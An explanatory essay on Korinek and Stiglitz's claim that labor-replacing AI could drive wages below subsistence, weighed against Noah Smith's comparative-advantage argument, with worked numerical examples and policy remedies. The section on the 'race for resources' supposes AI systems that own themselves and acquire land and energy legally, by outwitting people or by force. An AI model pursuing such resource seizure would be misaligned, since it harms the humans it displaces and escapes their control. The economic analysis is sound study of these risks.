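# Korinek and Stiglitz on AI and the return of Malthus: could cheap machines push wages below a living?

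## How wages are set, and what the dispute is about

Labor economists ask what an hour of human work would be worth if artificial intelligence (AI) led to a machine that could do any job and that firms could copy cheaply. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz (2017) answered that it could be worth less than it is today, and perhaps less than a person needs to live on. They meant real wages, which are what a wage buys after allowing for prices. They argued that in the long run people might be unable to afford land, energy and other scarce resources.

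The usual reply is that machines took over a great deal of work in the past and wages rose anyway. It also relies on the principle of comparative advantage, by which a person who is worse at everything still has something worth selling. In *Artificial Intelligence, Worker-Replacing Technological Change and Income Distribution*, their slides for a February 2018 talk, Korinek and Stiglitz (2018) use "techno-pessimists" for people who think AI is just the latest wave of automation, painful for some and harmless in the long run. Their "techno-optimists" expect AI to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), the ability to do all the economically valuable work that humans can do, and to make human labor redundant. These labels can mislead because they describe expectations about the technology, and a techno-optimist can easily be pessimistic about wages.

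The chapter began as a talk that Stiglitz and Korinek gave in Toronto on September 14, 2017, with the economist Tyler Cowen as discussant, according to the program of *Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2017). This was the first conference on the subject held by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a US research organization, which meant it to set an agenda for economists working on AI. The text came out as a working paper that December. The University of Chicago Press published the conference volume in May 2019, according to NBER's *List of contributors, indexes* (2019), though the chapter is often cited with the date 2018.

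Korinek and Stiglitz discuss Malthus only in the last section before their chapter's conclusion, titled "AI and the Return of Malthus?" They call that section "somewhat more speculative" than the rest, and its model comes from Korinek's *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (2018). They base their claim that wages can fall on simpler models in the middle of the chapter, which use little beyond the standard theory of wages, so the claim does not depend on the Malthus section.

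### Wages and marginal product

An employer who wants a profit will not pay a worker more than the worker's output brings in. *The Theory of Labor Markets*, part of an OpenStax textbook, gives the example of a worker who makes two widgets an hour, each selling for $4. That worker brings in $8 an hour, so the firm will pay at most $8 an hour.

A firm's hiring depends on the marginal product, the extra output from one more unit of an input. It normally falls as a firm adds people to the same equipment. In OpenStax's example, the first worker adds four widgets, the second three, the third two and the fourth one. At $4 a widget, those additions are worth $16, $12, $8 and $4. If the going wage is $8, the firm hires three people. All three earn $8 because they are interchangeable, and losing any one of them would reduce output by two widgets.

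Now suppose three people want work, and someone brings in a machine that does exactly what one of them does. Economists would call the person and the machine perfect substitutes, meaning one can replace the other at a fixed rate, so only their total matters. The firm now has four workers in effect, and the fourth adds one widget. For all three people to keep their jobs, the wage has to drop to $4.

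Output has risen from nine widgets to ten, or from $36 to $40, but human pay has fallen from $24 to $12. The machine earns its owner $4. The remainder goes to the owner of the equipment, whose income has doubled from $12 to $24. Equipment complements both human and machine labor, so it is worth more when there is more of either to use it.

Machines can also complement workers. A typist produces more pages with a computer than with a manual typewriter, and a ditch digger moves more dirt with a backhoe than with a shovel. Having more of such machines raises the worker's marginal product. Theory alone is therefore not enough to determine whether a new machine will raise or lower wages. Korinek and Stiglitz think most AI innovations will help at least some jobs, but that AI progress overall is more likely to substitute for labor.

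All of this assumes that employers compete for workers. Actual pay also depends on bargaining, as Korinek and Stiglitz acknowledge when they discuss minimum wages, but both sides start from marginal product.

### Fixed land and Malthus's mechanism

Adding workers need not lower the marginal product of labor if equipment can grow too. Under constant returns to scale, doubling every input doubles output, so twice as many workers with twice as much equipment make twice as many widgets, and an extra worker adds as much as before. But if one input cannot be increased, the marginal product can still fall. Equipment, chips and machine labor are reproducible factors, which means people can make more of them. Land and some natural resources are non-reproducible factors.

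CORE Econ's *Explaining the flat part of the hockey stick* illustrates the difference with a farming example. (The hockey stick is a graph of living standards over the centuries, which is flat for a long time and then steep.) On a fixed area of land, 800 farmers grow 504,000 kg of grain a year, or 630 kg each. On the same land, 1,600 farmers grow 778,000 kg, or 486 kg each. If the land had doubled too, they would have grown 1,008,000 kg under constant returns.

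Thomas Robert Malthus, an English clergyman, combined this fact about land with a claim about people in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798). He argued that when people are better off, more children are born and fewer people die young. Suppose, as CORE Econ does, that the subsistence level, the income a person needs to survive and, in a Malthusian model, to replace themselves, is 500 kg of grain per farmer. Below that level, the population shrinks. On this land, 1,500 farmers get exactly 500 kg each. If there are fewer farmers, each has more than enough, so the population grows back to 1,500 and the average harvest falls to 500 kg. If there are more, some die or have fewer children until the population and the average harvest return to those levels.

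Then a better plough lets the 1,500 farmers grow 600 kg each, and for a while they live better. But 600 kg is above subsistence, so the population grows until there are 2,100 farmers with 500 kg each. The total harvest has risen from 750,000 kg to 1,050,000 kg, but all of the increase feeds the additional people, so nobody eats better than before the new plough.

Malthus's account roughly fits English history before 1800, but not what followed. CORE Econ compares population with an index of average wages in which the 1860 wage is 100. In 1280 England had just under five million people and the index stood at 61. The population fell after the Black Death, reaching 2.3 million in the fifteenth century, and by the 1490s the index was at 96. By 1610 both figures were close to their 1280 levels again. In the 1860s, however, England had nearly 20 million people and the index was at 100.

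In Malthus's model, labor is itself a reproducible factor. It grows slowly, and each unit costs one subsistence income to maintain. Korinek and Stiglitz begin their speculation with the idea that machines might take over the role of the growing population and compete with people for scarce resources.

### Comparative advantage

The more hopeful side of the dispute relies on a result from trade theory. CORE Econ's *Comparative advantage, specialization, and markets* explains it with two people, Greta and Carlos, who both need apples and wheat. In a year Greta can grow 1,250 apples or 50 tons of wheat. Carlos, whose land is poorer, can grow 1,000 apples or 20 tons of wheat. Greta has an absolute advantage in both crops, meaning she can grow more of either one than Carlos can.

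But their opportunity costs differ. An opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative that someone gives up. Greta gives up 25 apples for every ton of wheat she grows, while Carlos gives up 50, so her opportunity cost for wheat is lower. His is lower for apples, because he gives up only 0.02 tons of wheat per apple and she gives up 0.04. This lower opportunity cost means he has a comparative advantage in apples, even though she is better at growing them.

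If each of them specializes, and Greta then sells Carlos 15 tons of wheat for 600 apples, both end up with more of both crops:

| | Growing everything alone | Specializing and trading |
|---|---|---|
| Greta | 500 apples, 30 tons of wheat | 600 apples, 35 tons of wheat |
| Carlos | 300 apples, 14 tons of wheat | 400 apples, 15 tons of wheat |

The price in that deal is 40 apples per ton of wheat, and any price between 25 and 50 would leave both of them better off. Greta would refuse 20, since she can grow 25 apples herself for each ton of wheat she gives up. *Comparative Advantage*, an entry in Econlib's economics encyclopedia, explains that a price that suits both people exists whenever their opportunity costs differ.

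Greta buys apples from a worse apple grower because her own time each year is limited. OpenStax's *What Happens When a Country Has an Absolute Advantage in All Goods* describes a camper named Jethro who is faster than his friends at every chore. He is 80 percent faster at building fires and cooking but only 10 percent faster at putting up tents, and he has the same 24 hours in a day as everyone else. The group does best if he cooks and leaves the tents to the others.

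The result means that Carlos is better off trading than on his own, but he may not have enough to live on either way. Suppose his land were a tenth as good for both crops, so that a year's work gave him 100 apples or 2 tons of wheat. He would still have to give up 50 apples to grow a ton of wheat, so he would still have a comparative advantage in apples, and Greta would still gain by trading with him at 40 apples a ton. He could trade 60 apples for 1.5 tons of wheat and keep the other 40, but he might still starve.

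### Four outcomes that often get merged

In that last case, Carlos has work, but his wage isn't enough to live on. People who argue about AI and jobs often fail to distinguish four things: whether a person has work, whether the wage is enough to live on, labor's share of income, and a person's income from all sources.

Malthus's farmers show how much the four can differ. CORE Econ's farmers keep whatever their plots yield, which is 500 kg each at the resting point. But the figures for 1,400 and 1,600 farmers (723,000 kg and 778,000 kg) imply that an extra farmer around that point adds only about 275 kg. A landlord hiring farmhands in a competitive market would pay them about that much. So roughly 275 kg of each farmer's 500 kg is a return to work. The other 225 kg is rent, which is income from owning something scarce, beyond what it takes to keep it in use.

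Everyone on this land has work, but nobody earns a living wage, defined here as a real wage at or above subsistence. This is true even though the labor share, the fraction of income paid for work, is about 55 percent. Farmers have just enough total income to live on because each also owns a plot. A farmer who sold the plot and spent the proceeds would still have a job at the same wage, but could not live on it.

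Korinek and Stiglitz put labor's share of output in modern economies at 60 percent. That share could collapse without hurting any worker. If output rose tenfold while total wages stayed the same, labor's share would fall to 6 percent, but workers could still buy as much as before. Korinek and Stiglitz describe such a case, in which the wage holds steady as the labor share goes to zero. A shrinking labor share is therefore weak evidence that people are getting poorer, whatever it means for inequality.

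Employment is not a good guide to living standards either. Korinek and Stiglitz worry about what the remaining jobs would pay. Like other economists, they reject the "lump of labor" idea that there is a fixed number of jobs for machines to use up. But at the extreme, low wages could also cause unemployment. If a worker's marginal product fell below the cost of living, workers paid the market wage could not feed themselves well enough to stay productive, and without outside support some of them would have no job.

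Total income is wages plus everything else a person receives, such as rent, dividends and government payments. When wages are close to zero, someone with enough land or shares can still do very well, but people who own only their labor need others to share income with them.

### What a machine costs

The phrase "the cost of machines" is also ambiguous. In their slides, Korinek and Stiglitz wrote that where AI can replace labor, the "user cost" of AI machines determines competitive wages, and that this might be less than a human subsistence income. The user cost of a machine for an hour is part of the price of building it, plus power and upkeep. If a firm can get an hour of machine work for $2, a person who does the same work equally well cannot charge more than $2 an hour.

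The cost of a machine can also mean its opportunity cost, the value of the other work it could be doing. Suppose the same machine could earn $50 an hour designing drugs. Its owner would then give up $50 for every hour it answered telephones, much as Greta gives up wheat when she spends an hour among the apple trees. A person who answers telephones would be competing with a machine that costs $50 an hour to use, although its power and upkeep still come to $2.

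Both figures can be correct at once, but only while machines are scarce. Anyone who can supply a machine hour for $2 and sell it for $50 will keep supplying more until the price falls toward the cost, or until an input such as chips or energy runs short and the cost rises toward the price. What a person could still charge for an hour of telephone work depends heavily on how long the gap lasts and which way it closes.

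## The argument: from replaceable workers to a Malthusian race

Korinek and Stiglitz assume that machines will not stay scarce. In the fourth section of their chapter, Korinek and Stiglitz write the economy's output as

Y = F(K, H + M)

K is capital, such as equipment and buildings, H is human labor and M is machine labor. F is the technology that turns these inputs into output, with constant returns to scale. The plus sign makes people and machines perfect substitutes. Korinek and Stiglitz call this technology worker-replacing and describe it as a stark case. This economy has no jobs that only a person can do. Anyone who expects such jobs to survive AGI has reason to dispute this assumption rather than the later steps, which are mostly standard economics.

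### Why one more machine moves income from labor to capital

In the widget example, the three workers lost $12 and the owner of the equipment gained $12. Korinek and Stiglitz prove that, with constant returns to scale, workers' losses equal equipment owners' gains for any small addition of machine labor.

Under constant returns, paying every input its marginal product uses up exactly the whole output:

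(H + M) × F_L + K × F_K = Y

F_L is the marginal product of labor, which is also the wage, and F_K is the marginal product of capital. One more unit of machine labor raises output by F_L, and its owner receives F_L, which accounts for all of the new output. But labor is now a little more plentiful relative to capital, so the wage falls and the return on capital rises. The higher return has to come out of the pay of the labor that was already there:

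(H + M) × (fall in the wage) = K × (rise in the return on capital)

The same holds for anything that complements labor. If machines could replace only unskilled workers, for example, skilled workers would be among the winners. Korinek and Stiglitz stress that the winners have done nothing to earn the extra income, and they later use this to justify taxing it.

### The fork in the long run

So far the amount of capital has been fixed. In the long run, people can build more of it, along with more machine workers if these are cheap enough. In their slides for the 2017 Toronto conference, Korinek and Stiglitz give machine labor a production cost. As that cost falls, the economy reaches what they call a singularity point, where it becomes cost-effective to start fully replacing people with machines. They see this as the economic side of what technologists such as Ray Kurzweil call the singularity.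 But because it depends on cost, the economy could reach it without machines being more intelligent than people.

Past that point, labor is a reproducible factor, and wages depend on whether people can expand the other factors of production too. Short accounts of the argument tend to leave out this condition. *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, an article about Korinek's work from the Darden School of Business, where he teaches, goes straight from superintelligent machines to most people falling below subsistence.

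If people can make more of every input, investors build equipment along with machine labor, so K grows in step with H + M and the wage stays the same. Output can grow exponentially through investment, even without new inventions. Machines do a growing fraction of the work, so the human share of income falls toward zero. Korinek and Stiglitz call this the "Panglossian world", after the optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*. They consider it benign if workers care about how much they earn and not how their income compares with other people's.

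The transition could still be painful. If equipment takes time to catch up with machine labor, demand for human labor typically falls for a while, and Korinek and Stiglitz cite research in which catching up takes decades. But if investors expect the machines and build equipment early, wages can rise for a time.

Now suppose production also needs something in fixed supply, such as land. As machine labor multiplies, each unit of labor has less land to work with, so real wages fall and landowners take the gains. Korinek (2018) states both results in *A Synopsis of My Work on AI and the Future of Humanity*, saying that workers are "not necessarily hurt" when everything is reproducible but are hurt when land or another fixed factor matters.

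The fixed factor can be land for housing, even if that land plays no part in production. If rich landowners take the best locations in a city, workers may have to move to the outskirts and commute, and end up worse off even though their pay buys as many manufactured goods as before.

Korinek and Stiglitz think scarcity will probably limit growth eventually, but they also describe how innovation works against that limit. As land takes a larger share of income, inventors have more to gain from finding ways to use less of it. If other inputs are poor substitutes for land, all technological progress eventually goes into making land more productive. Doubling what an acre can produce is much like adding a second acre, so the effective supply of land depends partly on how fast this kind of progress goes.

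### A worked illustration

The following numbers are an illustration and do not come from Korinek and Stiglitz. Let output be

Y = √(T × (H + M))

where T is an input in fixed supply, say 400 units of land. There are 25 people, and each needs an income of 1 to subsist. With this formula, half of output goes to labor and half goes to landowners as rent.

Without machines, output is √(400 × 25) = 100. Labor receives 50, so the wage is 2, and landowners receive the other 50. If the 25 people own the land equally, each has an income of 4.

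Then someone invents a machine that does exactly what a person does and costs 0.5 to sustain. At first a machine earns nearly 2, so people build more. They stop at 375 machines, when another would earn only enough to cover its upkeep. Output is now √(400 × 400) = 400, and the wage is 0.5.

| | No machines | 375 machines, T = 400 | 375 machines, T = 6,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 400 | 1,600 |
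| Human wage | 2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Human wages as a share of output | 50% | 3.1% | 3.1% |
| Rent on T | 50 | 200 | 800 |
| Income per head if humans own everything | 4 | 8.5 | 56.5 |

The human wage in the middle column equals the upkeep of a machine because owners add machines until the last one earns only its upkeep, and a person who does the same work earns the same amount. If each machine did the work of two people for the same upkeep of 0.5, the wage would fall to 0.25. In general, the wage equals a machine's upkeep divided by the number of people whose work it does, regardless of how much a person needs to live on.

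Even so, income per head has more than doubled if the 25 people own the land and the machines. Output is 400 and upkeep takes 187.5, which leaves 212.5, or 8.5 each. Of that, 0.5 is wages and 8 is rent, so a person who owns no land has only 0.5.

In the last column, the same 375 machines work with sixteen times as much land, and the wage is 2 again. The income figure there leaves out the cost of expanding T. Human wages are 3.1 percent of output in both machine columns, although the wage is four times as high in the last one.

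The wage would not stay at 2 if T stopped growing at 6,400. A machine would then earn 2 and cost 0.5, so people would build more machines until the wage fell back to 0.5. In the Panglossian case, the wage stays unchanged only if the other inputs keep growing as fast as machine labor.

### When the wage is too low to hire anyone

In this example, a wage of 0.5 is half of what a person needs, which is low enough to cause unemployment. Underfed workers produce less, so an employer can gain by paying more than the market-clearing wage, the wage at which everyone who wants a job finds one. At that higher pay, employers hire fewer people. Korinek and Stiglitz draw this argument from a model of developing countries that Stiglitz published in 1976.

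The result is harsher with the machines in the illustration. An employer would have to pay 1 to keep a worker fit for a job that a machine does for 0.5. No employer would do that, so the only people with jobs would be those, such as landowners, who could accept 0.5 because they also had income from rent or government support. People who needed a wage to survive could not take these jobs.

Korinek and Stiglitz also expect unemployment if machines displace workers faster than those workers find new jobs. This unemployment can end as people find other work, but unemployment caused by pay below subsistence would end only with higher wages, cheaper necessities or outside income.

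### The race for resources

The argument so far assumes that people own the machines and receive whatever the machines earn beyond their upkeep. In the sixth section of the chapter, Korinek and Stiglitz consider what happens if humans "do not or cannot assert ownership rights" over AI. This is a further premise that the wage model does not imply. They think people could keep control of AI systems only somewhat more intelligent than humans, for instance by threatening to switch them off. If the gap were much larger, they compare humans' position to that of a two-year-old trying to enforce property rights against adults.

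In his 2018 model, Korinek treats people and AI systems the same way. Both use resources to maintain themselves and multiply, and both supply labor. Like Malthus's farmers, each population grows when it has more than it needs to subsist and shrinks when it has less. Output depends on human labor, machine labor and a fixed factor T, such as land or energy.

Machines improve faster than humans do. Human biology changes slowly, so food and housing turn into future humans at about the rate they always have. Korinek and Stiglitz contrast this with Moore's law, by which computing power per dollar doubles about every two years. A given amount of energy and silicon therefore sustains more and more machine labor.

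In the illustration, suppose the AI systems come to own themselves and the land. They collect rent as well as wages, and spend all of it on adding to their numbers. If the people die out, the machine population levels off at 1,600, where upkeep takes the entire output of 800. A human worker would then earn 0.25.

Korinek argues that such an economy need not collapse for lack of human buyers, because the machines use the output themselves.

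He finds that if machine productivity keeps growing, the marginal product of human labor and the number of humans both go to zero, with three exceptions. Any one of them is enough for humans to survive:

- Humans keep the property rights, so AI systems receive their subsistence and humans receive everything else.
- AI systems have no use for any of the fixed factors that go into what humans consume.
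- AI systems need some good that only human labor can help produce.

AGI would make it hard for people to rely on their labor being needed. They may be protected at first because AI mostly needs different resources. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that early on, AI will mostly use scarce inputs that people have little interest in, such as silicon, and humanity as a whole will gain from trading with it. But AI systems also need energy and space for their hardware, and as they multiply, they raise the price of both. That leaves property rights as the main protection.

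The most important asset to own is the fixed factor. In the middle column of the table, machines earn only their upkeep, so owning them adds nothing to human income, and all the extra income comes from land. Korinek similarly suggests that machines in a human-owned economy could equally be "emancipated but broke". Humans therefore lose the race only if AI systems also get hold of land and energy. In *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, Korinek (2018) describes how AI systems might save more patiently than people and buy resources legally, or take them by outwitting people or by force.

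Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that the population might shrink because, as land and energy become more expensive, more people decide they cannot afford to raise children with the space and education they want for them. They do not expect mass starvation. They are also not sure that humans will lose the race. In the 2017 draft they wrote that humans "will lose" unless someone acts, but they changed this to "may lose" in the version published in Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They also mention that AI might find ways around each shortage in turn, since people use only about 0.1 percent of the energy that reaches the earth from the sun.

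### The remedies, and Cowen's doubt

Korinek and Stiglitz's main remedy for low wages is to tax the owners of fixed factors such as land. Most taxes discourage something useful, but a tax on land does not reduce the amount of land. In the illustration, rent rises from 50 to 200 when the machines arrive, while total human wages fall from 50 to 12.5. A tax of a quarter of the increase in rent would raise 37.5, enough to restore every worker's former income, and landowners would still have more than three times their former rent. Taxing equipment is harder, because a government would have to distinguish old equipment, whose owners have received a windfall, from new equipment it wants people to build.

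For the case where AI systems own themselves, Korinek and Stiglitz suggest a human "reservation". People start out owning some of the scarce resources, and the law would forbid them to sell these to AI systems. Without such a law, many would sell, because AI systems could use the resources more profitably and offer a high price. Because energy gets used up, people would need permanent rights to a flow of it. Another option is to pay people an income that rises with the prices of scarce resources, because a fixed sum of money would buy less and less land and energy as the AI population grew.

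Korinek has since returned to the subject with the economist Lee Lockwood in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*. The paper treats taxing autonomous AGI systems as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to take from a stock that is still breeding. Taxing more now leaves less to tax later, so the best rate depends on how much people discount the future.

Korinek and Stiglitz admit in a footnote that all of these remedies assume superintelligent AI will not use its powers to override property rights. They doubt that anyone could halt AI instead, partly because a graduate student in a garage might build the first superhuman system. In a New Delhi lecture, *AI, Worker-Replacing Technological Change and Income Distribution*, Stiglitz (2017) said that if human labor earns less than subsistence and redistribution is not feasible, society would have to choose between halting AI and "allowing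 Malthusian forces to play out".

Whether redistribution is feasible is largely a political question, and Korinek and Stiglitz leave politics outside the scope of their chapter. Tyler Cowen, their discussant in Toronto, took it up in his own chapter of the volume, *Neglected Open Questions in the Economics of Artificial Intelligence* (Cowen 2019). He agrees that once robots can make robots, energy and possibly land would limit production, but he doubts that a democracy could redistribute nearly all of its income. The nearest examples he can find are Brunei and Qatar, where citizens receive a lot of money from the government and foreigners do much of the work. Both are monarchies whose rulers can use oil and gas money to buy off potential opponents. Norway shares out oil money too, but it would be about as rich as Sweden or Denmark without oil, so its citizens do not depend on whoever controls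 the wells.

Two small monarchies are limited evidence, and neither was a democracy that later deteriorated. Still, Cowen identifies a real weakness in the tax proposal. People whose labor is worth little have less bargaining power, and they would depend on a transfer that the government has to renew every year. Cowen suggests considering land, a birthright grant or shares in a national investment fund for everyone. In the illustration, people who own their share of T have an income of 8.5 without any transfer.

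Giving people assets would still leave out those in countries that have few to give. Cowen expects land and energy to determine which economies do well, and he notes that voters who support redistribution at home are much less willing to send money abroad.

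## Do history and comparative advantage protect wages?

People would need land grants or transfers only if wages fell, and the past two centuries suggest that wages might not fall. Machines took over most farm work and then much factory work, and people moved into services. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2024) points out that the median American still earned about 50 percent more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation. He thinks new kinds of work may be the reason. Nearly everyone in a farming society did the same few tasks, while people now work in jobs as varied as dance therapy and digital marketing. So far, new human tasks have appeared faster than machines have taken over old ones.

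### Why wages rose after 1800

Korinek and Stiglitz accept this record and give three reasons for it. People accumulated capital, so each worker had more equipment. Technology made an hour of human labor more productive, which economists call labor-augmenting progress. And people chose to have smaller families, so population growth used up only part of the gains. CORE Econ's farmers would have kept the gains from their better plough if their population had not grown.

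Korinek and Stiglitz call this escape from Malthus lucky and say it is "not guaranteed to last forever". Earlier waves of automation left large areas of work that only people could do, but AGI would not. Smaller families limit the supply of human labor but would not slow the growth of machine labor. More equipment would still help wages, but it would have to grow as fast as machine labor.

Korinek and Stiglitz suggest that rapid innovation in agriculture can be seen as a cause of the Great Depression. Farms needed fewer workers, food prices and farm incomes fell, and farmers bought less from the cities. Many farmers could not afford to move or retrain until the Second World War, when government spending drew them into urban factories. Most accounts of the Depression give more weight to banks and monetary policy, but the example shows how workers can lose for years from a technology that later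 makes almost everyone richer.

### What the historical argument has to assume

New jobs have always followed automation, but AI may be different. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage*, a reply to an optimistic essay by David Oks, accepts the pattern but points out that the new jobs were increasingly cognitive. People moved from fields to factories to offices, and AI is now automating office work.

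Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, work out the conditions required for wages to keep rising. They divide all work into very small tasks and rank these by complexity, measured by how much computation a machine needs to do them. In their model, machines can do every task below a certain level of complexity, and that level keeps rising.

In this model, a new job is a new combination of old tasks. A prompt engineer, who writes instructions for AI systems, chooses a goal, writes a draft, reads the result and decides whether to try again. People did all of these things long before the job existed. So a new job doesn't protect people's wages if machines can already do its tasks.

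Suppose there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, so some are always left for people. Production needs all the tasks, so the labor of people who do the remaining ones becomes more valuable as machines produce more of everything else. Wages can then rise forever, provided investment in capital keeps up with automation. With the values Korinek and Suh use in their simulations, wages keep growing as long as the share of tasks left to people shrinks by less than 18 percent a year. In their "business-as-usual" scenario, that share shrinks by 1 percent a year, output grows by about 2 percent, and wages grow at roughly the same rate as output.

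But the human brain has finite computing power, so there may well be an upper limit. In that case machines eventually do every task, and wages collapse however much people save and invest. Korinek and Suh simulate this with full automation after 20 years and after five. In the slower case, wages rise a little and then collapse before machines reach the last task. In the faster case, wages collapse after about three years, while output grows by 18 percent a year. "Collapse" here means that a unit of labor earns no more than a unit of capital, which is a large fall but not to zero. The model has no subsistence level, so it doesn't show whether people could live on that wage.

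A separate calculation in the same paper suggests that two centuries of rising wages are weak evidence that wages will keep rising. Korinek and Suh model an economy with ten times as much capital as labor and hold both amounts fixed while automation advances. Wages rise until machines can do about 83 percent of tasks. They then fall by about 85 percent, returning to their pre-automation level by the time machines can do 91 percent of tasks. Workers in that economy would have seen only rising wages until shortly before the collapse.

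In another scenario, AI automates a large share of tasks within a few years but leaves a long tail of hard ones. Wages collapse, then start to grow again around the ninth year, when investment catches up with automation. But if production also needs something in fixed supply, even an endless supply of hard tasks won't protect wages, because the fixed input holds back investment until automation eventually outpaces it.

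### What the 2026 job figures can test

In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the US payroll company ADP and found no economy-wide job losses associated with AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25 in highly exposed occupations, employment in June 2026 was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. This seems to be mainly because firms hired fewer young people, and so far employment has changed much more than base pay. The researchers do not claim that AI caused the gap, which shrinks when they account for education.

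A Statistics Canada study found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to CityNews' *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). The hiring rate for workers aged 15 to 29 fell from 4 percent to 3.3 percent in jobs with little exposure to AI. In jobs more vulnerable to AI, it fell less, from 3.2 percent to 3 percent.

Neither study can test a claim about full replacement, because both describe an economy in which AI does some tasks and people do the rest. In Korinek and Suh's model, wages can rise at that stage whether or not a collapse follows. Korinek and Stiglitz could therefore be right about AGI even if economists had found no effect in 2026. Large job losses wouldn't have proved them right either, because wages might still recover, as they do in the scenario with a long tail of hard tasks.

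### Smith's argument from comparative advantage

Smith grants that AI may become better than people at everything, but his main argument is that most people could have well-paid jobs anyway. He gives the example of a venture capitalist who hires a secretary despite being the faster typist.

The secretary, like Jethro's friends at the campsite, gets the job only because the better worker's time is limited. So Smith needs a limit on AI that does not apply to people. He chooses compute, because the world has a finite amount of it at any given time and human brains use none. Energy would not work, since people need it too.

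The version on Smith's blog, Noahpinion, illustrates this with a gigaflop, used here as a unit of compute. With one gigaflop, an AI doctor can provide an appointment worth $1,000, while a human doctor's appointment is worth $200. But the same gigaflop could produce $2,000 of electrical engineering. Using it for the appointment would produce $1,000 less, so the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, even though the AI's appointment is worth five times as much.

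Smith expects human workers to be well paid because AI would make their customers rich. He writes that if income per head reached $10 million, rich people would not hesitate to spend $300 on a haircut or $2,000 on a doctor's appointment.

### What the human doctor can charge

Korinek had answered this kind of argument two years earlier, in an interview with the economics writer James Pethokoukis. In Pethokoukis (2022), *5 Quick Questions for … Economist Anton Korinek on AI*, he says that comparative advantage means people can gain from trade, but does not mean that they can live on what they get. When Carlos's land was a tenth as good, he gained from trade but could not live on what he got.

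We can use Smith's numbers to see when this becomes a problem. Suppose five human appointments are as good as one AI appointment, so an AI can do the work of one human appointment with a fifth of a gigaflop. Then the human doctor cannot charge more than a fifth of what a gigaflop earns elsewhere, because patients could otherwise get the same care for less by renting compute.

At first a gigaflop earns $2,000 in engineering, so competition from AI limits the human doctor's price to $400. Patients value her appointment at only $200, so this limit does not affect her pay, and she could charge more if patients became richer. Now suppose that people build so much compute that another gigaflop earns only $500 in engineering. Owners move compute into medicine, where it earns more, until an AI appointment also costs $500. She can now charge at most $100.

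| What a gigaflop earns elsewhere | Cost of AI doing one human appointment's work | Most the human doctor can charge |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $400 | $200 |
| $1,000 | $200 | $200 |
| $500 | $100 | $100 |
| $50 | $10 | $10 |

The doctor is as good at her job in the last row as in the first, and she may still have a comparative advantage in medicine and a full list of patients. But her pay has fallen by 95 percent because compute has become cheap.

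Smith replies that compute can never become cheap in this sense. He argues that as AI becomes more abundant, society becomes richer and spends more, which raises the value of AI's best uses. The opportunity cost of using AI for anything else therefore keeps rising "without limit", however little AI costs to run.

But the doctor's ceiling depends on what one more gigaflop would earn, which can fall even as total wealth rises. In the earlier example with fixed land, people added machines until output had quadrupled, but by then an additional machine earned only about a quarter as much as the first. Earnings per added machine held up only if land grew too. So Smith's reply works if everything else production needs grows as fast as compute, but he gives no reason to expect that.

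A better defense is that cheap AI would also make goods cheaper. If prices fell by more than 95 percent, the doctor could buy more with $10 than she used to buy with $200. A commenter on *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* says the outcome depends on whether wages or prices fall faster. Prices could easily fall faster for software or legal advice. That is less likely for food and housing, because they need land and energy, which AI also needs.

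### Horses

Smith takes this problem seriously and illustrates it with horses, an example he found in a 2013 blog post by Cowen. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their numbers still fell steeply once people had motor vehicles. This happened even though calories were getting cheaper, because horses also needed stables on urban land and people to look after them, and their owners could make more money by using the land and time for something else.

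Smith thinks energy would be the scarce resource for people. If more energy were all it took to make more compute, the owners of AI might bid up the price of energy until other people could not afford fuel or even food. He mentions a human precedent in India, where historians think that growing cash crops for distant buyers worsened a famine that killed millions of people in the late 1800s.

One objection to comparing workers with horses is that a farmhand can drive a tractor, so engines made people more productive even as they replaced horses. This is a good explanation of why people did better than horses in the twentieth century, but it applies only if the machine needs a driver, and AGI could do the driver's work too.

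Unlike horses, people can also own things and vote. Smith expects most governments to tax the owners of AI or limit AI's energy use before they let their citizens starve. He may be right, but in that case politics protects people, and comparative advantage has little to do with it. The Indians who went hungry lived under British rule and could not vote the government out.

Smith also objects that energy may not be the main obstacle to making compute. According to Rock's law, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, while energy prices have changed little. That suggests there are other bottlenecks, which would limit AI without diverting resources from people.

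The blogger Steve Newman questioned this in emails to Smith in March 2024, which he published as *Conversation with Noah Smith* (Newman). He asked why someone who cared only about wealth would spend resources on keeping people alive instead of building more chip factories. Even if each factory cost more than the last, he argued, the world could still build more, or keep building the older kind. Smith agreed about the factories and said that whether it would pay in the long run to keep turning energy into compute "depends on technological considerations".

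Korinek and Suh agree with Newman. They expect chips and chip factories to be bottlenecks in the short term, when compute may earn very high returns. But people can make more of both, so compute may eventually earn no more than other capital, though the adjustment could take a long time. Smith's doctor might therefore do well for years before her ceiling falls.

### Smith's clarification

When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he added an introduction to correct readers who thought he had promised good jobs for everyone. He wrote that he had said only that such jobs were possible. One thing that could preserve them, he wrote, is a limit on AI that does not apply to people, such as a shortage of compute or restrictions on the land and energy that data centers can use. He wrote on Noahpinion that the real economic danger is that AI will "gobble up all the land and energy, leaving too little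 for human use".

This is very close to what Korinek and Stiglitz wrote in 2017. They too expected people to gain from trade with AI until competition for land and energy made both unaffordable. Their remedy is also similar to Smith's. They would forbid people to sell their share of scarce resources to AI systems, and he would limit how much data centers can buy. In his emails to Newman, Smith also suggested nationalizing natural resources and paying the proceeds to the public, as Alaska does with some of its oil money. That would have much the same effect as a tax on land.

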